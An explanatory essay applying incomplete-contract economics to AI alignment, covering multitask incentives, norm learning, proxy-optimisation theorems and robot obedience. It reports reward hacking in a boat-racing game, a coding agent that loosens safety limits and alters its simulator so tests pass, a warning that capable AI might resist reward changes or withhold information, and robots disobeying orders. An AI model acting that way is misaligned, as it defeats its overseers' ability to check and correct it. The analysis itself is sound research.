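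A human agent has interests of her own, while an AI system has only the goal its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the comparison still holds because the designer and the system are in conflict as soon as the written reward differs from the true one. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets collecting points without ever finishing the race. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the same distinction between people, who bring conflicting values to an agreement, and an AI system, whose objective conflicts with ours because nobody can write it out completely and correctly.

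### When a stronger incentive makes things worse

Sometimes the best contract leaves out something that the principal could easily measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) illustrated why with the dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for high scores may make teachers work harder, but it also draws their effort away from what the tests don't measure.

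Suppose a teacher without a bonus spends 10 hours a week on test preparation and 10 on creative thinking, because she likes doing some of each. Every extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour away from creative thinking. Adding x hours of test preparation also takes effort, which reduces her payoff by ⅜x². An hour of either kind of teaching is worth 6 to the pupils. If the school pays a bonus of b for each extra hour, she chooses x to maximise bx − ⅜x², which gives x = 4b/3.

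| Bonus per extra hour | Test preparation | Creative thinking | Gain to pupils | Cost to teacher | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 hours | 8 hours | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 hours | 6 hours | 24 | 24 | 0 |

A bonus of 6 pays the teacher the full value of test preparation, and it would be the best choice if test preparation displaced nothing. Here it does no better than no bonus, and a bonus of 3 does better than either. If an hour of creative thinking were worth 12, the best bonus would be zero, and if it were worth more, the school would do best to discourage test preparation.

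When the school can measure test preparation exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces to:

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task makes work on the other harder for the teacher, and C₂₂ is the rate at which unmeasured work makes further unmeasured work harder. In the example, the formula gives 6 − 6 × ½ = 3.

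Holmstrom and Milgrom also found conditions under which any bonus is harmful. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail. Suppose an hour of work on speed tires the builder as much as an hour of work on detail, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Even a tiny bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the best contract pays a fixed fee.

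Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. In their self-driving car example, the designer can easily reward speed, but rewards for cooperating with other drivers are much less reliable. She may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the reward for cooperation still has some effect.

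This advice depends on something else drawing the agent towards the unmeasured task. The teacher likes teaching creative thinking, so she does some of it for a fixed wage. A robot that maximises a reward function has no such liking. If speed is the only term in its reward, halving the weight on speed changes nothing, since the fastest route still scores highest. Weakening the car's reward for speed helps because its reward function also includes a rough measure of cooperation with its own weight, whereas an unarticulated consideration has no measure or weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved theorems about what happens to omitted attributes when an AI system optimises the rest.

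### Deciding what the contract leaves open

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone has to decide what to do. Economists call the authority to decide a control right, and ownership is its most familiar form. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, early work in the field found that joint profit is highest when control goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. If that party is the agent, the principal may do best to sell her the firm, because an owner bears all the consequences of her decisions, including those nobody thought to list.

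Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while the managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this difference by ownership. A franchisee who neglects her restaurant to raise this month's sales damages her own asset, so a strong sales incentive is fairly safe. The same incentive is riskier with a hired manager, who doesn't own the restaurant.

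To "sell the firm" to an AI system, a designer would reward it for the overall results of the activity it contributes to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a photo-tagging system's reward might depend on the size of the social network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on measures like these. A reward based on them could have reflected the offence even though no designer had listed offence as a feature.

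The imagined staffing system of 1970 could have used the employer's profits in this way. Replacing a typist costs money, so the system would have had some reason to stop sending women to offices they kept leaving. But a typist who put up with her supervisor because she needed the wage might have cost the employer very little. LaCroix points out that a system can be misaligned even if it performs almost perfectly and is fully transparent, because it can serve one group at another's expense. The staffing system would have learned the employer's interests rather than the typist's.

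A right to decide is also of little use without information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction drawn by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to impose a decision, and real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. Aghion and Tirole found that agents have less reason to learn about a situation if they expect a well-informed principal to overrule them, so a principal who stays ignorant can sometimes encourage them to learn. This creates a trade-off for AI, because people need information to oversee a system properly.

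The parties could instead leave a gap on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. The designers in He and Dragan's paper did something similar when they revised a car's reward after seeing it misbehave. But the old contract sets the starting point for bargaining over the new one, so a party who benefits from the old terms can demand compensation for giving them up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently capable AI system might resist changes to its reward, or withhold information that would prompt people to make them. They suggest that uncertainty about the true reward may help, because an uncertain agent has reason to value a person's correction.

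Another reason to leave a gap in a contract is that a judge may fill it better later. The judge will know what happened, while the parties can only guess when they write the contract. People who expect such a judgement also have reason to behave well before any dispute arises.

### The vase and the implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when people put it to work, there is a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover hired on the same terms, paid for each box with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

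She does so because courts and customs add implied terms to her written contract, including one against breaking the client's belongings. If she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. The client relies on these implied terms too. He knows he will forget to mention things, but he hires her anyway because he expects her to work out what the contract leaves out.

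Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main claim is that AI systems need a comparable ability. They do not propose giving a system a list of norms, which they think would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and delay their recovery. A system therefore has to predict what the community would condemn in the particular circumstances, and count that condemnation as a cost. One simple way to write this is:

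r′(a) = r(a) − c × p(a)

Here r(a) is the written reward for action a, p(a) is the probability that the community would judge the action wrong in that context, and c is the weight on its disapproval. Suppose that going straight through the vase earns 2 points more than walking around it, and c is 20. In an ordinary house, p might be 0.9, so the expected penalty is 18 and the robot goes around. With urgent medical equipment, p might be 0.05, so the expected penalty is 1 and the robot goes straight through.

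The written reward still has no feature for vases, but the robot draws on what the whole community knows about right and wrong, which is far more than one designer can list. This makes the approach attractive for considerations that the designer overlooked but other people understand.

Learning norms also differs from learning what an individual wants. Norms are lasting patterns in how a group behaves, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that they can't be reduced to individual preferences. A person may avoid breaking the vase partly because she has already considered how others would react.

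So far this is a conjecture supported by an analogy with people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* reports no experiments. A designer would also have to replace the penalties that keep human movers honest, since an AI system doesn't need a reputation to find work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building a penalty for disapproval into the system, much as people internalise guilt and shame.

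In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks what limits are implied when a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which ways of making money are acceptable or when the agent should ask for permission. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

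### Carrying the idea over to language models

Language models have made part of the vase problem easier, because they learn much about norms from their training text. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to these models. They treat the developer or user as the principal and the model as the agent. The contract consists of an action by the model and a reward for the response it produces.

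Developers often learn this reward from human choices between pairs of responses. If x is the user's prompt and y₁ and y₂ are two responses, a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers y₁ is:

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function r until it predicts the recorded choices well. But people judge only a limited number of prompts and responses, so the contract is incomplete everywhere else. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to write long answers because they score well, even when the extra length doesn't help the user.

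Stanczak and colleagues look to society for ways to fill the gaps. One is normative competence, the ability to judge what behaviour is appropriate in a given setting. A model without it might recommend an evening at a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol. Norms also change. Many employers once considered remote work unprofessional, and a model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could repeat that view. Stanczak and colleagues find much less research on updating a model's norms than on updating its factual knowledge.

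Economics offers rules for combining the interests of different groups. One is Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Stanczak and colleagues warn that this standard can preserve an unfair status quo, because improving a model for a minority may make it slightly worse for the majority. They therefore recommend explicitly including equity in the reward. They also draw on law and politics for external rules, documentation and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.

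Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave the technical details to later research, so their proposals remain untested. They also caution against treating alignment as a contract that experts simply need to finish, and would rather the people affected kept helping to decide what models should optimise for. They argue that people sometimes feel a practice is inadequate without being able to explain why, and work out the reason by talking to one another, as Farley's class at Cornell did. An AI developer could support such conversations, but the participants would still have to discover the missing consideration themselves.

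### Contracts for things nobody can describe

A well-known result from Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, seems to make this discovery unnecessary. They proved that, under certain conditions, a contract can serve people just as well when they cannot describe future events as when they can describe them fully. They call this the irrelevance theorem. People ultimately care about payoffs, meaning how good or bad an outcome is for them, so they can agree on payoffs now and fill in the physical details later.

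For example, suppose a buyer will need one particular good next year. That good will be worth $100 to her and any other will be worth nothing, but neither she nor the seller can describe the right one yet. They agree that the seller will propose a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay $100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller gets the $100 only by offering the right good, so he offers it. They can share the gain through a payment in advance.

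More complicated contracts need a way to stop people lying about their payoffs. In one of Maskin and Tirole's schemes, one party reports which actions are possible and what each is worth to both sides, and the other party may challenge the report. Suppose the first party claims that an action is worth 10 to him when it is worth 6. The challenger can make him choose between the action and a payment of 9. He would choose the action if it were worth 10 to him, so taking the money exposes the lie. Large fines discourage both false reports and groundless challenges.

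The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, even if they can't say what would cause them.
- Both parties learn the true situation afterwards.
- A court can check whether a proposed action is possible.
- The best contract never needs to distinguish between two situations that have the same payoffs.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or they dislike risk.

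Maskin and Tirole show how the requirement about equal payoffs can fail. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he shirked. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that pays for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. Effort also makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the parties can't foresee the colours, they must base pay on quality, and the worker bears the risk of bad luck. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, likewise notes that being unable to describe events can matter when the theorem's conditions fail.

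The theorem was largely a criticism of other economists' models, which assumed that people could calculate the payoffs from a contract but could not write suitable terms. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) describes the same tension between assuming rational parties and assuming that contracting is costly. Maskin and Tirole accept that such costs matter in practice.

A typist in the 1970 office who had already left several jobs might have expected some assignments to make her miserable, even if she couldn't name the reason. A contract modeled on the buyer's could have let her refuse any assignment without penalty or explanation. Wood had no such right, which she could have used even without the vocabulary she lacked. Theorists of choice describe a related preference for flexibility, in which people keep options open against possibilities they can't specify.

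Refusal has limits even when people know that something is wrong. The typist needs somewhere better to go, and her leaving, like Kate Harps's transfer, doesn't protect the next woman.

In the strict version of the case, the theorem's assumption about foreseeing payoffs fails. Someone in Connie Korbel's position, who was harassed in every job she can remember, forecasts the worth of a new job from those jobs. She has no estimate of what a job would be worth without harassment, so a right of refusal can't help her if every offer looks normal. The assumption that the parties learn the true situation afterwards also fails, because she may finish a job without recognising the harm it did her.

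Reward inference has the same weakness. A designer could include hypotheses in which some unknown factor makes an outcome much worse, which would forecast payoffs without describing that factor. But the agent would still need evidence about when the factor was present, and people can't report losses they don't recognise.

### What the courts added

Implied terms would not have protected the women in the 1970 office. The mover avoids the vase because she expects people to blame her for breaking it, whereas a supervisor who harassed his typist in 1970 could expect little blame. A system that predicted the community's judgement accurately would have set p close to zero, so it would have sent a typist to his office if doing so earned 2 points more than the alternative. Improving the system's predictions of norms would only have made it more confident in this mistake.

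The result depends partly on whose norms the system learns. In the milder version of the case, some typists could have explained what was wrong, and a system that gave weight to their judgements might have found disapproval that their employers did not share. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems to learn a community's durable patterns of behaviour, and in many offices the durable pattern was that the woman left and the man stayed.

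The courts eventually applied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to sexual harassment without a new statute. Title VII prohibits American employers from discriminating because of sex in the terms and conditions of employment, but it does not mention harassment. In *Williams v. Saxbe* (1976), a federal district court held that a male supervisor who retaliated against a woman for refusing his sexual advances had discriminated because of sex. This was the exception among the six early district court rulings. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court went further and held that harassment could violate Title VII by creating a hostile working environment, even if the woman suffered no economic loss.

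This is good evidence for third-party completion. If Congress had listed forbidden acts in 1964, it probably would not have included sexual harassment. Because it used a broader phrase, judges could apply the law to a wrong that its drafters had not described. An AI designer might similarly write some terms broadly and let an outside body decide what they cover.

But the judges recognised the wrong only after women had named it and argued about it in public. Paulette Barnes's complaint against the Environmental Protection Agency failed in a district court in 1974, then succeeded on appeal in July 1977 under the same statute. The new name may not have caused the change, and Barnes had brought her case without it because she could describe what her supervisor did. Wood could also appeal to a third party, the New York Department of Labor, but it could not fill a gap she was unable to describe.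 A staffing system that relied on the courts would have kept making the same assignments until at least 1976.

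## What optimisation does to the attributes left out

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores cuts back on teaching creative thinking only so far, because the extra test preparation tires her, but a machine may have no such reason to stop. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens to the things people value when an agent optimises, as far as it can, a reward function that omits them.

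### A recommendation system with four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value L attributes of the world. Attributes are like features, but they are defined by what people care about, whether or not any reward function refers to them. A state is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and true utility rises whenever any of them rises. The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The other attributes are called unmentioned.

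Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The model represents this with a cost function that increases with every attribute and can't exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot moves gradually through the possible states until the proxy is as high as possible, and the designer knows nothing else about its route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

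true utility = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The limit stands for users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, at (2, 2, 6, 6). It might then pass through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
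| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first uses up the spare capacity, which harms nothing. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement. These trades help until all four attributes reach 5, the best possible state, then do harm. By (7, 7, 1, 1) people are back where they started, although the proxy has more than tripled. The final step gives up the last 2 points of diversity and well-being for 0.14 points of revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own run of the example, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

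### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the robot settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot settles in a state where some unmentioned attribute is still above its lower bound.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly reduces the cost, because the cost increases with every attribute.
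3. The saving can pay for a small rise in an attribute that the proxy includes.
4. The proxy ignores the first change and goes up with the second, so the new state has a higher proxy value.
5. The robot therefore had not reached the highest proxy value, which contradicts the assumption that it optimises completely.

At (7, 7, 1, 1), for example, cutting well-being from 1 to 0.9 frees 0.19 units of the budget, which is enough to raise revenue from 7 to about 7.014.

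In this proof, an omitted attribute falls to its minimum whatever the reason for the omission, whether nobody has a word for it or the designer knew about it but could not measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, though, that this isn't always bad, because the minimum may be the right level for an attribute that people care about only slightly.

### How large the loss can be

Their second theorem is about the size of the loss. It connects two statements:

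- For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have true utility of at least u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy that omits some attributes and every unmentioned attribute, true utility ends up no higher than u if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

By the theorem, each statement implies the other. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Here, compactness means that if the robot keeps changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually becomes either impossible or worse than u.

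*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. One example illustrates the theorem with only two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty can't go below 0, the robot raises happiness to 4.25, and true utility is also 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, while true utility drops to −5.68. The robot gives up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness, and with a bound of −100 it would give up 100 for practically the same gain.

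The proof that compactness leads to such losses resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among all states worth at least u. If the lower bound allows it, the robot can still raise the proxy value from that state by reducing an unmentioned attribute. No state worth at least u has a proxy value that high, so the robot must end up in a state worth less than u.

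Compactness fails when a trade never stops being worthwhile. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up buys one unit of y, which people value twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can rule this out. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as:

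sensitivity = (gain in utility from a small increase) ÷ (rise in cost from the same increase)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much people gain from putting slightly more resources into it. If each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and some further technical conditions hold, the set is compact.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the loss depends on the lower bounds. With beauty bounded at 0, a robot that starts at (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The recommendation system can also raise true utility. If the designers leave out only well-being, the system ends with 5.77 of each of the other three attributes, for a total of 17.3, up from 16. The squares in that example also prevent an unlimited loss. A negative number has a positive square, so the system would gain nothing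 by pushing well-being below zero.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. If u is below that value, every state is worth at least u, so the set stretches to infinity. Yet a proxy can do serious harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth suggests asking instead whether the best possible states have some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. If they do, the first theorem already implies that a robot that settles on the proxy's maximum will miss them. This conclusion is more modest than unlimited loss, but it requires much weaker assumptions.

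A proxy that includes every attribute can still make the wrong trade-offs between them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies of this kind, which increase with everything people value. Their example is a restaurant agent whose proxy counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that some proxy of this kind drives true utility down to a given level exactly when there is a state worth no more than that level in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. This does not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy, but fairly ordinary mistakes in the weights also do damage. If the recommendation system maximised 10A + 10B + C + D, it would end at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), which is worth 15.5 and still below the start.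 Adding a missing consideration to the proxy may therefore protect it very little if its weight is much too small.

### Whether the attributes compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in all their results that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same idea to a powerful AI whose goal covers only some of the goods people consume. Providing the other goods, which might include fresh water or oxygen, uses up output that the AI could put towards its goal, so it provides as little of them as possible.

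Omitted attributes often compete in this way. Walking around a vase takes time that a robot could spend moving boxes. But some omitted attributes increase along with those the proxy includes. Suppose the same conversations produce both engagement quality and well-being, so that B and D are always equal. A system that maximises A + B would choose about 8.2 for revenue and 4.1 for engagement quality, and well-being would also be 4.1. The total is 16.3, slightly higher than at the start, even though the proxy leaves out well-being.

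Such ties may not last. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which the two kinds of goods can be separated only with a technology that does not exist yet, so people keep receiving both until the AI discovers it. Likewise, if the recommendation system learned to produce engagement without well-being, the total would fall to 14.1. An omitted attribute can therefore look safe for years and then lose its protection because the agent has become more capable.

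The imagined 1970 staffing system relied on a similar link between the typists' welfare and the cost of replacing them. That link would have broken once the system learned which typists could not afford to resign. The theorems predict nothing about considerations that neither compete with the listed attributes nor depend on them.

### Leaving the other attributes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is a robot that keeps every unlisted attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy to the true utility of the listed attributes, with the unlisted ones held at those values. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the example, the robot would keep C and D at 6, which uses 72 of the 100 units and leaves 28 for A and B. It would stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where true utility is 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

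If the human doesn't know which attribute is missing, she can't tell the robot what to hold constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes. Side-effect penalties are meant to address this by limiting changes to the world as a whole, so nobody has to list the attributes.

Even a perfect version of this remedy would only keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. If well-being had started at 1, the system would have kept it at 1. A staffing system that changed nothing outside its list would have left harassment as common as it was.

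### Changing the proxy along the way

In the second remedy, the human steps in at regular intervals, reviews everything that has happened so far, and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This isn't enough by itself because, in the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before she can react. The best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

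Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources for the proxy. They prove that listing the J attributes with the highest sensitivities then guarantees the human an improvement, provided those sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest. The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must not change the world faster than she can check on it. The robot must also not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

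In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, revenue and engagement have sensitivities of 0.25, and diversity and well-being have sensitivities of 0.083. The human should therefore begin by listing revenue and engagement, as the designers did. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and she should switch the system off. The designers' mistake was to keep using their initial choice of attributes as the values changed.

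Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the others constant. Under their assumptions, this always leads to the best possible state, though they note that each remedy is hard to implement.

The human in this model can give the robot only J of the L attributes, but to choose the right ones she has to know how much she values all L. Suppose she has never thought about well-being and judges the system by A + B + C. An efficient system could move from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (5.66, 5.66, 6, 0), raising A and B by reducing well-being to zero. True utility would reach 19.5 when the spare capacity ran out, then fall to 17.3. Because A + B + C would rise from 10 to 17.3, she would have no reason to intervene. Replacing the proxy wouldn't protect well-being if the new one also left it out.

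The off switch is easier for her to use because, as with the typist's right to refuse an assignment, she doesn't have to explain her decision. But the switch doesn't help if the loss looks normal to her.

### How much a designer would have to convey

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count the attributes missing from a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, instead measures how much information a proxy carries about what people want. In their model, the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1, and the proxy are both consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the final outcome. The agent knows its environment well and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

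Marklund and his colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the result with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best that people could expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or their preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, would fall over. The primordial value, m, is the best they could expect if a highly capable agent pursued a goal unrelated to theirs. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something people could not live with, so in the cases the researchers consider, m is close to zero and far below V₀. Any result below a safety threshold T, which lies between the two baselines, counts as a catastrophe.

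Only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe here. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for preventing power cuts and passing regular simulation tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get any of its code accepted.

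To measure what the designer must convey, Marklund and colleagues use mutual information, written I(r\*; r̂). This is the number of bits that the proxy r̂ provides about the true reward r\*, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length and the agent builds its proxy from that, the message must contain at least I(r\*; r̂) bits. Their main theorem gives a minimum for any proxy that keeps expected true reward at or above T:

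I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × d(T ‖ m + σ/2)

The standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case is σ. The function d measures how different two probabilities are:

d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This factor grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Here a is the probability that a capable agent succeeds when it aims for the outcome that is easiest to achieve on average across environments. If a is one in a thousand, the designer needs to identify roughly a thousand safe outcomes before the agent can expect to be able to achieve one of them.

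Suppose T is 0.5, m + σ/2 is 0.01 and a is one in a billion. Then d is about 2.33 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That is only about 290 megabytes, but a person choosing between two options supplies at most one bit each time, so she would have to make at least 2.3 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more information. An outcome for the coding agent is its entire future history of prompts, data and logs. They guess that specifying one such history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these histories.

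### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires the rewards of different outcomes to be statistically independent. An agent that learned that people dislike one blackout would then learn nothing about whether they dislike a blackout a minute later. A feature list is at the opposite extreme. With 1,000 features and 32 bits for each weight, 32,000 bits determine the reward of every possible outcome. Human preferences presumably lie somewhere in between.

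Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and *a* becomes the probability of reaching the easiest group. They argue that the bound may still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument depends on the groups being narrow. If people's preferences depended on only a few broad distinctions, a capable agent could nearly always reach any group it aimed for, so *a* would be close to 1 and the bound in the example above would drop to little more than 2 bits.

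The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are possible, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Both assumptions exclude sources of information about what people want. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent might learn something about their preferences by observing those surroundings. Marklund and colleagues list this as one advantage of updating a reward over time, along with feedback on what the agent does and questions about uncertain outcomes. They leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

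Counting bits instead of attributes lets us include considerations a person can't name, because her choices can carry information about anything that affects them. If Wood had turned down every post under a certain professor, her refusals would have been evidence of a consideration she didn't mention to the Department of Labor. An agent could use this evidence only if its hypothesis space included rewards that depend on who the supervisor is.

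### Limited capability

The same paper has a more hopeful result, which its authors call Goldilocks' Law. They take the best of the uninformed policies as defaults and let the agent depart from them only to a limited extent:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π)

P₀ gives every default policy π the same probability. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent picks a default policy at random, and as λ grows, it more often picks the policies with the highest proxy scores.

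In a hypothetical set of a million default policies, about half have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. The rest have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, except for one that exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 10.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.005 |

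A little optimisation pressure helps because better policies usually score higher on the proxy. Doubling that pressure ruins the result because the exploit's enormous proxy score outweighs its rarity.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some positive amount of pressure does better than V₀ for some proxy, however few bits that proxy contains. The result requires only that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others. They build the proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent random noise. Increasing the pressure slightly from zero then raises the expected true reward, because the noise cancels out on average and the shrunken true reward remains.

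Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its earlier version during training or stopping training early. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. But a restrained agent gives up some of the good it could have done.

A designer can't use the theorem to work out how much pressure is safe. In the table, the difference between λ = 1 and λ = 2 is obvious only because the true rewards are given. A proxy that leaves out an attribute also has systematic errors, unlike the noisy proxy in the proof. If the recommendation system starts at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), even the slightest push towards more revenue and engagement lowers true utility.

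What counts as safe also depends on the choice of defaults. For the power company, Marklund and colleagues set the contemporary value, V₀, to the value of running the grid as people already run it. V₀ then includes any harm that is already common, so leaving that harm in place counts as safe. The same happens in inverse reward design when familiar behaviour sets the zero point.

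## Robots that notice a missing feature and ask to be taught it

When people step in because they dislike what a robot is doing, the robot has a chance to discover that its feature list is incomplete, but it can easily miss that chance. In the coffee-carrying example, three demonstrations left the robot 85% confident that the person cared about her laptop, when she was protecting her face. Suppose someone then moves the laptop away, and she orders the robot to take the 3-metre detour around her. The 2-metre direct path no longer crosses the laptop, so it scores 1 point higher than the detour under both of the robot's candidate rewards. A robot that acts on its own estimate will ignore the order. Repeating the order won't change the robot's beliefs, because the order has the same probability, about 27%, under both candidates.

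### Why missing features make a robot disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a robot should follow orders. In its model, a person knows the true reward weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot treats each order as evidence about the weights, then takes whichever action looks best. If its features and its model of the person are right, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. Some disobedience is therefore useful, since a self-driving car, for instance, shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

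A robot with the wrong features can disobey good orders, because it can follow an order only if some set of weights makes that action the best one. Suppose a robot has two features, and each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at low, medium and high speed. High speed is best if the two weights add up to more than zero, and low speed is best if they add up to less than zero. No weights make medium speed better than both, so the robot won't follow an order to go at medium speed. Now add a feature for spilling, which is 1 at high speed and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1, 1 and −3, low speed scores −2, medium 0 and high −1, so medium speed is best and the robot can follow the order.

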